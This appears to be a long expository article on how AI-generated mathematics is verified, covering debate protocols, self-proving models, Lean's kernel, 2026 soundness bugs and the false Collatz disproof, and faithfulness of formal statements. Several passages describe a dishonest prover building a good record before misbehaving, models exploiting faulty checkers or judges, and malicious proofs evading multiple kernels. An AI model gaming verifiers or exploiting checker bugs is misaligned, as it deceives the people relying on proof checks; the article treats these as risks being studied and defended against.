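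In the 2025 version, the prover can obtain stability by supporting each claim at the bottom of an argument with a majority vote over pieces of evidence, provided there is enough independent evidence for each claim. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (August 2026), by an independent student who asked readers to check the reasoning, argues that this can fail when the evidence is not independent. Suppose a claim has eleven pieces of evidence, each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases. If all eleven rely on the same faulty source, they fail together, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Checking the pieces one by one would not reveal the difference, because each has the same 10% error rate in both cases.

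Even a correlation of 0.01 makes any amount of evidence equivalent to at most 100 independent pieces, by the formula for effective voters given earlier. The student suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and distrusting the vote if the resulting risk is too high, but a dishonest prover could behave well until it had built up a good record.

The July 2026 definition of stability already allows for subclaims that fail together. For a majority vote among eleven true subclaims, each with a 10% chance of changing, it limits the chance of a wrong majority to about 18%, and the chance in the shared-source case stays within that limit. The student's analysis therefore weakens the 2025 method of constructing stable arguments more than the corrected theorem. Anyone who counts eleven studies as eleven separate reasons still has to show that they are separate. *Correlated evidence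 can quietly break debate's stability construction* quotes an admission in the 2025 proof that the protocol can't check this.

### Equilibrium play and trained models

The main result about incentives in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper is that, at a Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly, where ε measures how closely the conditions hold. At such an equilibrium, the prover commits to the strategy that does best for it, given that the estimator will then choose its own best response. Real models, however, reach their strategies through training, which may stop far from the best possible play.

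These conditions are strict. For the theorem to guarantee correct answers on 95% of questions, ε must be 1%. With ρ = 4 and three levels of debate, both players must then come within about 0.00004 of their best possible payoff, when a single final round can be worth up to 1. The argument must also be stable on all but about one in 25,600 questions, and the prover must be able to answer its subclaims equally reliably. Training may work under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

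The proof shows that a good estimator exists but does not provide a practical way to train one. It constructs the estimator by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the estimator's probabilities to reduce their error. Each adjustment requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always faces something close to a best response. They also say that developers can judge whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff. But a high payoff is reassuring only if the estimator is near its best response, because a dishonest prover can get a high payoff against a weak estimator.

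The theorem also assumes that the estimator has access to the same knowledge as the prover. In the discussion of the 2025 article, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where a flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. Two copies of one model meet this condition most easily, but they can also share mistaken beliefs.

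People can make systematic errors too. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, imagined a judge who rates pleasant claims as likely and unpleasant ones as unlikely. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to exploit this bias. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem. Debate is a quicker way to reach the verdict people would give after examining every part of an argument, so if that verdict would be wrong, even a perfect debate can reproduce the error.

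After training, the process may no longer involve people. For example, the 2023 proposal for doubly-efficient debate is to trust the first model's output in everyday use unless the second model points out a flaw. Whether a flawed output is accepted then depends on how well the second model learned to find flaws during training.

### Self-proving models

Amit and colleagues avoid these assumptions by using a fixed program as the verifier. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove it to this program. People write the verifier for one task and prove that its soundness error is small. That guarantee holds for every question and every model, however poorly trained.

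The model's ability to produce proofs has no such guarantee. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that it gives an answer and convinces the verifier on a question drawn from a stated distribution. If verifiability is β and the soundness error is s, the model answers correctly at least β − s of the time. It may do badly on unusual questions, but the verifier will then reject its proofs.

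Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how this works. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and a model can prove it with three lines:

- 212 = 4 × 53
- 159 = 3 × 53
- 212 − 159 = 53

The two multiplications show that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both also divides their difference, which the subtraction shows is 53, so no larger number divides both.

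In general, the verifier accepts a positive answer y only if y divides both numbers and the model supplies whole numbers u and v for which 212u + 159v = y. In the example, u is 1 and v is −1. A dishonest model could answer 1, which divides both numbers, but it would then need u and v for which 212u + 159v = 1. No such u and v exist, because 212 and 159 are multiples of 53, so the sum is always a multiple of 53. An answer of 106 fails because 106 does not divide 159. Any accepted answer must be a multiple of 53 and must also divide 53, so it can only be 53. The soundness error is therefore exactly zero, regardless of how much computing power the model has or how persuasively it writes.

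Amit and colleagues trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

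After training on accepted proofs alone, the model gave the right answer but failed to prove it on 38.5% of the pairs. A user who insisted on a proof would have rejected all these correct answers but would never have accepted a wrong one. Showing the model the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding greatest common divisors, enabled it to prove most of them.

Amit and colleagues also prove that training on accepted proofs can produce a model with high verifiability, but only under a concavity condition that neural networks generally do not satisfy.

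For each task, the method so far needs a separate model and a program that can recognise a correct answer. That program needs only a few lines of arithmetic for divisors, but for the contract in the debate example it would need an exact definition of what the client wanted.

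## What does a proof assistant guarantee, and can its checker be wrong?

Unlike the verifier for greatest common divisors, which works on one kind of question, a proof assistant has a single checker for every statement in its formal language, from simple sums to the Riemann hypothesis. As long as this checker is sound, nobody has to trust the language model that writes a proof. But in July 2026, Lean's checker accepted an invalid proof that a famous conjecture was false.

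### Statements as types and proofs as terms

*Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* includes a theorem short enough to take apart:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 :=
  by decide
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and statement, and the second tells Lean how to find a proof.

In most programming languages, a type is a kind of value. The number 7 has the type "whole number", and a program that requires a whole number rejects text. In Lean, statements are also types. The values of the type "2 + 2 = 4" are proofs that 2 + 2 = 4, and the type "2 + 2 = 5" has no values. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A term is an expression for a value, so proving a statement means writing a term whose type is that statement, and checking the proof means checking that the term has that type.

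`decide` is a tactic, a small program that builds the term, which here is `of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`. In this term, `Eq.refl true` is a proof that true equals true. When Lean checks the term, it evaluates a test of whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and gets true. `Eq.refl true` therefore also proves that the test's result equals true, and `of_decide_eq_true` turns this into a proof of the theorem. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the test would give false. The term would then need a proof that false equals true, which `Eq.refl true` does not provide, so Lean would reject the term.

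The kernel is the program that makes this final check. It compares every definition and term with the rules of Lean's logic. The tactics can contain any number of mistakes, and so can the elaborator, which fills in details that people leave out. A faulty tactic or language model may fail to find a proof, but the kernel rejects any bad term it builds. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in a set of slides, "You only need to trust the small kernel." Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) rely on this when they use AI provers to verify cryptographic software.

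A proof can also use axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, and ordinary mathematics uses them freely. The first, as Carneiro (2025) writes it, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second makes related objects equal when a mathematician groups them together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third, the axiom of choice, provides an element of any collection known not to be empty, without specifying which one.

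An unfinished proof can contain the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a proof of anything. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2, and it would work equally well for 2 = 3. The placeholder is useful in drafts and easy to detect, because it enters the finished term as an axiom and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem. The list also includes any axioms the author has added. If someone declared the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "proved" it in one line, the command would list that axiom.

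### The propose-and-check loop

A developer gives the language model a Lean statement with the placeholder `sorry` in place of its proof. The model writes a proof, and Lean either accepts it or returns an error with its location and the goal that remains. The model uses the error to revise the proof and tries again. If the theorem is too hard to prove directly, the model can state several lemmas, leave `sorry` in each and check that the theorem follows from them. It then proves the lemmas one at a time, splitting them further where necessary, until no `sorry` remains.

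In earlier experiments, models that reviewed their own work often failed to locate the faulty step. Lean locates it without relying on the model's ability to find its own mistakes. Lean also makes retries much safer, because a sound kernel rejects every wrong proof, however many the model submits. If the kernel has a bug, however, each retry is another chance to trigger it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, also used the loop for training. It searched for proofs in Lean, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to take the kinds of steps that led to accepted proofs. For the hardest problems, it trained on many variants of each one before returning to the original. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean.

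In August 2026 Anthropic used the loop on a much larger scale, to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, set out to test whether Claude could make progress on the translation. Claude finished it in 11 days, working largely on its own.

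Claude divided the work into "cards". Each card held one theorem statement and, once the system had accepted a proof, that proof. A graph recorded which cards depended on which. Anthropic reports that the finished version has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code (about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate) and uses only the three standard axioms. If even one theorem in a thousand had contained an error, there would have been about 30 errors, any of which might have undermined the result.

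### The guarantee and its conditions

When Lean accepts a proof and lists its axioms, the statement follows from those axioms by the rules of Lean's logic, provided that the kernel applies the rules correctly and that the compiler, supporting software and hardware run the kernel as written. This guarantee is useful only if the logic is also consistent, meaning that it cannot prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent logic could prove false statements as well as true ones.

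Hardware faults are the easiest to deal with, since a second run on another machine is unlikely to fail in the same place. Faults in the supporting software are harder, because every copy of Lean has them. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a picture of Lean showing its usual blue check marks beside a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the problem to a function that cuts pieces out of text. The fault was outside the kernel and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company's researchers found it while trying out a new way to review code with GPT-5.6.

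How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For everyday work, the check marks are enough. For a proof that may be malicious, it recommends a tool called comparator.

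To use comparator, a person writes a "challenge" file containing the statement with `sorry` as its proof, and lists the permitted axioms. The prover supplies a "solution" file. If the check succeeds, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only the permitted axioms and has passed the kernel. According to a copy of the tool's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the conditions for this guarantee include that the kernel is correct and that the user has not already tried to compile the solution. Lean files can run code during compilation, so an earlier attempt might have altered the challenge.

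### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by three and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" written with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

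The kernel left out a check that Lean's logic requires for one complicated kind of definition, so the mistake was in the program, not in the theory behind it. Definitions written in the normal way were safe because the elaborator would have caught the error, but Kumar's proof used code that passed a definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested banning such code. De Moura objected that an attacker could also write the compiled files directly, and that the kernel must reject bad input whatever its source.

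The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator did not help either, because it relied on the same kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but the old version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept certain expressions. Kumar's proof put one of these in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's.

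Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Either way, using two checkers with unrelated faults did not provide the protection that independence usually gives, because a prover who knows both faults can exploit them in one proof. The attack still needed a separate bug in each program, and the current version of nanoda would have stopped it.

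A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was translated from the official code. Mario Carneiro, who develops lean4lean, is proving that it follows Lean's logic. De Moura thinks completing that proof would have exposed the bug.

### Should the kernel be smaller?

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that the bug resulted from Lean's design. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new types of object, including complicated ones. In systems such as HOL Light, the kernel contains only a few basic principles. Other code must construct new types from these principles and prove that they behave as intended. A mistake in that code can make a construction fail but cannot add a false theorem.

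Paulson also doubts the value of storing complete proofs so that a second program can check them. Older systems don't need to keep proofs, because a program can create an object of type "theorem" only by calling one of the kernel's inference rules. Stored proofs use a great deal of memory, and he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted.

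Two days later, de Moura gave examples that partly answer this. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the Lean team search for bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found several more programming mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But the examples came from a deliberate search, so they do not show that a second checker has ever stopped a false theorem in ordinary use.

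Paulson, who has long worked on the rival system Isabelle, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in it too. He compares building everything from basic principles to breaking rocks. The smaller kernel removes a source of error, while Lean's stored proofs let strangers repeat the whole check with different software. Being able to repeat the check mattered a great deal when the Riemann proof appeared four months later.

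### The bug hunt

The Collatz episode was one of several that summer. On 22 July, the developers had corrected another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug did not affect comparator, because malicious code could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel. The search for bugs continued through August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that adversarial testing with AI had uncovered three soundness issues, all of which the developers corrected. The Lean Language Reference warns that some of the bugs corrected that summer still affected proofs exported from Lean, so comparator could accept an invalid proof unless the user also ran a checker such as nanoda.

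A burst of bug discoveries is hard to interpret. The kernel had few known soundness bugs before 2026, partly because little effort had gone into looking for them. Each fix removes a bug but doesn't show how many remain. Anyone who wants to pass off a false proof can also use the AI models that helped the developers find bugs.

A model might exploit a bug in the checker without being told to, if finding the bug were easier than proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The apparent cases were publicity stunts in which a person had made an agent look sneaky. Breitner works on Lean and is well placed to notice such attempts, but this is one developer's experience, not a systematic search. Models in self-play have learned to exploit faulty judges without being told to, and a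 training program that relies on a faulty kernel would reward an invalid proof that the kernel accepts as much as a valid one.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels and by proving that some of them work. Breitner's first attempt, begun on 30 July, was a version of nanoda that justified each step in set theory as it ran, so a mistake in the checker would have shown up as a missing justification. This version could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

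The next design, con-leche, moved that work into a single proof about the checker itself. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). In such a model, each type corresponds to a set and each term to a member of its type's set. The statement "false" corresponds to the empty set. A proof of "false" would have to be a member of that set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept one.

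The proof covers every input, including those nobody has tested, and rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof. It also doesn't make the checker slow. When checking Mathlib, Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The compiler could still translate con-leche incorrectly, or the software for handling large numbers could contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into Rust, producing con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. Because Rust has its own compiler and supporting software, a false proof that passed both checkers would probably have to exploit faults in two unrelated sets of tools.

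Since version 4.35.0, released in autumn 2026, users have been able to repeat all these checks with one command. `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox, which limits what malicious code can do. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. The main obstacle is size. Some people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, which de Moura says the present method of exporting and rechecking cannot handle.

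### Why one assumption always remains

Con-leche's proof has its own assumptions. The official Lean kernel checked it, so in principle the proof could rely on a bug in that kernel. People also have to confirm that the proof's formal definition of a model matches the intended meaning. Finally, the proof assumes that the set theory used to build the models is consistent.

More work can reduce the first two risks, but some version of the last assumption will remain because of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931). Under this theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. So if Lean's logic is consistent, any proof of its consistency in Lean must assume something that Lean's standard axioms do not establish.

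A stronger set theory could prove the consistency of the one that con-leche relies on, but we would then have to assume that the stronger theory is consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would offer no reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. Mathematicians trust standard set theory mainly because they have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. For a theorem in number theory, a possible inconsistency in set theory is a small worry compared with a possible programming mistake.

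### Buzzard's four questions and the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days before Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, the Xena Project. The post lists four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, especially one written by AI. The Lean community later used these questions as its four grounds for certifying the Riemann proof.

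Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and was already part of Mathlib. It states that if the Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeros at the negative even numbers are well known and not part of the conjecture. The function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. Experts had vetted this definition, but other conjectures are much harder to check. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

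The next step is to check that the code compiles, which can be difficult at this scale. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the work until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 modules, and Sutherland compiled all of them without an error. The Lean community blog notes that dozens of people reported the same result and obtained identical exported files, which makes a hardware fault a very unlikely explanation.

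Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes Buzzard's third question: "does the code prove the theorem as stated?" A library could use the right name for a theorem but change the definition behind it, or rely on an extra axiom. To rule this out, members of the community wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a separately written one in con-leche, then confirmed the match. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition there. The five main theorems, which include a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, use only the three standard axioms.

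The last question is whether the code exploits a bug in the official kernel. Here the summer's work on other kernels proved useful.

| Checker | Relation to the official kernel | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | – | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Written independently in Rust | Accepted the full export in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, partly translated from the official kernel | Accepted all modules, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |
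| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a consistency proof | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | Accepted |

The separate checks mattered because Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions in which Trail of Bits had made nonsense look like a checked proof. Blue check marks from that version alone would have been weak evidence that a 17-million-line proof by an AI was correct. But the community's checkers read only the inert export, and programs with different compilers and supporting software accepted it.

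The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36.0 declined to check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. They reported this separately from a rejection, unlike the proof-search system, which had recorded Claude's failed reviews as refusals. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition and accepted the proof. Declining a valid proof makes a checker incomplete, but it cannot cause the checker to accept a false theorem.

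Claude wrote both the Riemann proof and con-leche. This shared authorship is less of a concern because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and nanoda, which Bailey wrote, gave the same result on the Riemann proof. It would be a much more serious objection if con-leche were a language model reviewing the proof in ordinary language, because models often repeat each other's mistakes.

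Few machine-written proofs have had this much scrutiny. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems. When Buzzard wrote about it in November, nobody had systematically answered the four questions for many of them. He had no reason to expect the tests to fail. But for about 38 of the theorems, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

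## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel has checked that a formal statement follows from the axioms. The kernel cannot check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant, so a person or another program has to. A formalisation is faithful if it means the same thing as the original text. Running five kernels instead of one does not help detect an unfaithful formalisation, because all five check the same formal statement.

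### Statements that are false and statements that are too easy

On the Xena Project blog, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because compiling a statement does not prove it. The theorem needs the condition that a, b and c are positive.

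If a missing condition makes the formal statement false, the mistake does little harm once someone tries to prove the statement. A sound kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement, so every attempt will fail, and the failures may point to the missing condition. A statement that is too easy does more damage because the proof succeeds.

The Goldbach conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might rearrange n = p + q and write:

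```
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - p - q = 0
```

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. If n = 20 and p = q = 23, then n − p − q = 0, even though the two primes add up to 46. This works for every n, because there is always a prime larger than n. Lean would rightly accept a short proof of this statement, but the statement has almost nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. Writing n = p + q avoids the problem.

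People have also offered Lean code in support of claims it did not establish. In September 2023, Vega (2023) announced a proof of Goldbach's conjecture on the Lean community's forum, with a screenshot of Lean code as evidence. Eric Wieser replied that the screenshot showed no more than `#check False` would, which displays the type of an expression without proving anything. Buzzard added that Vega had used Lean to prove, or perhaps only to state, something else.

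Small changes in wording can produce either kind of mistake. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. The faithful version requires the set to be non-empty and states that there is a point x at which the function is at least as large as at every other point y. The second omits the non-empty condition and is false, because an empty set contains no such point. The third reverses the quantifiers and states only that for every y there is some x at which the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

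Contradictory hypotheses also make a statement too easy to prove, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. To say that N is the smallest period of a repeating sequence, an early version of one problem required that no number below N be a period. This rules out 0, but 0 is always a period because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could satisfy the condition, so a model could "solve" the problem by pointing out the contradiction.

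### Statements that need thousands of lines of definitions

A Lean expert can spot the mistake in the one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Other statements depend on definitions that nobody can understand at a glance. The Hodge conjecture is one of these, because it involves several concepts that are missing from Mathlib, where human experts check the definitions.

Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of code in more than 900 files, all from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families. Buzzard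 had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of these groups carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. This argument covers only mistakes that make the list too short. If one definition accidentally admitted every simple group, the theorem would be trivially true.

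Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but isn't the one readers care about. This is true of the 38 or so OpenAI results mentioned earlier. Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement, but someone who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

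### Audits of benchmark statements

The best measurements of how often people and models misstate problems come from benchmarks, sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. One of the most widely used, miniF2F, contains 488 competition problems, each in English and in Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the two versions differed for more than half the problems, and corrected over 300 of the Lean statements. Many of these had been easier than the English originals because they dropped part of the question, added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers. Sixteen problems could not be proved as written, for reasons such as missing brackets.

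Ospanov and colleagues then tested pipelines that start from the English problem, with one model translating it into Lean and another proving the translation. The strongest pair produced an accepted proof for 77.5% of the test problems. The figure fell to 49.2% when proofs of oversimplified versions of the problems received no credit. On two corrected versions of the benchmark, the same pair scored 69.7% when the English problem included the answer and 61.5% when the model had to find it. The 77.5% figure was therefore too high as a measure of how many competition problems the system could solve, although every proof included in it was valid.

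Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F, with about 10,000 problems in total. Their software raised 4,833 warnings and proved that something was wrong in 398 of these cases, for example by finding numbers that made the statement false. The other warnings need human judgement, and the versions overlap, so these figures do not give an error rate. They also found that correcting statements could raise or lower a prover's score, because some defects make a problem easier and others make it impossible.

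Some errors were already in the English text. In one problem, the claim is that if whole numbers x and y satisfy x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, and u = y − 2x, then x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3. But x = 1 and y = 4 is a solution with u = 2, and 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The author had swapped x and u, since u + x√3 = 2 + √3 in this example. A translator who corrected the swap without saying so would be unfaithful to the text, because a faithful translation would be false.

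### Ways to test a translation

A common automatic test is back-translation, in which one model turns the Lean statement back into English and another judges whether the result matches the original. Ospanov and colleagues compared such a judge with human experts on translations that two specialised models, Herald and Kimina, produced from the miniF2F test problems.

| Translator | Attempts allowed per problem | Correct according to the automated judge | Correct according to people |
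|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the judge passed fewer translations than the people did, so it must have rejected many good ones. With 128 attempts, it passed nearly everything. For at least a third of the problems, it accepted a translation by Herald that people considered wrong. As with proofs, retries give wrong translations more chances to pass. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better, but retries would weaken them in the same way.

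A judge can also examine each difference separately. *Fyan* (2026) describes an audit in which a model records how a formal statement departs from its source and grades the result. On the ConsistencyCheck benchmark, the audit missed 46 unfaithful statements. In each case, the model had noticed a difference but classed it as a permitted conversion. The audit also rejected 39 statements that were labelled consistent in the benchmark. When the researchers relabelled the benchmark under the audit's own, stricter definition, 29 of the 39 counted as inconsistent. The shared definition partly explains this agreement, but the result shows that the verdict depends on which changes the evaluator allows.

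Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, want evaluators to make those choices explicit. Their benchmark has 460 statements, with 4,982 links between English phrases and their Lean counterparts. Where a phrase has more than one reading, the benchmark specifies which one to use.

Another test is to have two translators formalize the statement separately, then try to prove the two versions equivalent in Lean. This test can mislead when both versions are theorems, because in Lean's logic "A if and only if B" holds whenever A and B are both true. Anyone who can prove the maximum theorem can therefore prove it equivalent to the trivial version with reversed quantifiers, although the two have different meanings.

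Comparing definitions case by case is more informative. The faulty Goldbach condition, n − p − q = 0, and the correct one, n = p + q, should hold for the same n. They disagree at n = 11, which passes the faulty test with p = 11 and q = 2 but is not the sum of two primes. This comparison can't reveal a misreading that the translators share, and models often make the same mistakes.

Test lemmas, which do not require a second translation, are small facts that should hold if a definition is right, such as that 11 fails the Goldbach condition or that a sporadic group has the known number of elements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues compare their own checks to software unit tests. The checks look for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses, and places where Lean's conventions might change the meaning. For example, Lean defines both 2/0 and the real square root of −1 as 0. Such checks work well on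 the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they cannot show whether a true, non-trivial statement is the intended one.

A library of vetted statements removes the need for a new translation with each proof. The formal Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib before Claude proved it, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof. But vetting can miss errors, and miniF2F was widely used for years before people found the errors in it. Libraries also change. When researchers wrote ProofNet, another benchmark, Mathlib had no definition of a "perfect set", so they wrote out their own. Mathlib has since added a definition, which a later version of ProofNet uses. The two definitions are interchangeable on paper, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent.

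Most of these methods ultimately depend on people reading the statement. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a case in which human readers found problems that Lean and AI reviewers had both missed. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Other AIs had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, writing on the Lean community's forum, examined one book in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry section and reported that the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. Each reader commented on only part of the collection, so their findings don't give an error rate for all 26 books.

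### The Navier–Stokes theorem and the prize question

A formal statement can match an official problem and still miss what most experts wanted to know. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it can. According to Quanta Magazine, a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and a Lean version passed the checker.

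The theorem is proved, but it concerns fluids under an external force chosen to cause the blow-up. The official problem statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, explicitly allows this. It lists four alternatives, and proving any one settles the problem. *No, AI hasn't officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* (De Domenico, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its result established alternatives C and D. De Domenico, writing two days after the announcement, objected to presenting the problem as solved before the argument had survived scrutiny. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI will not claim the prize.

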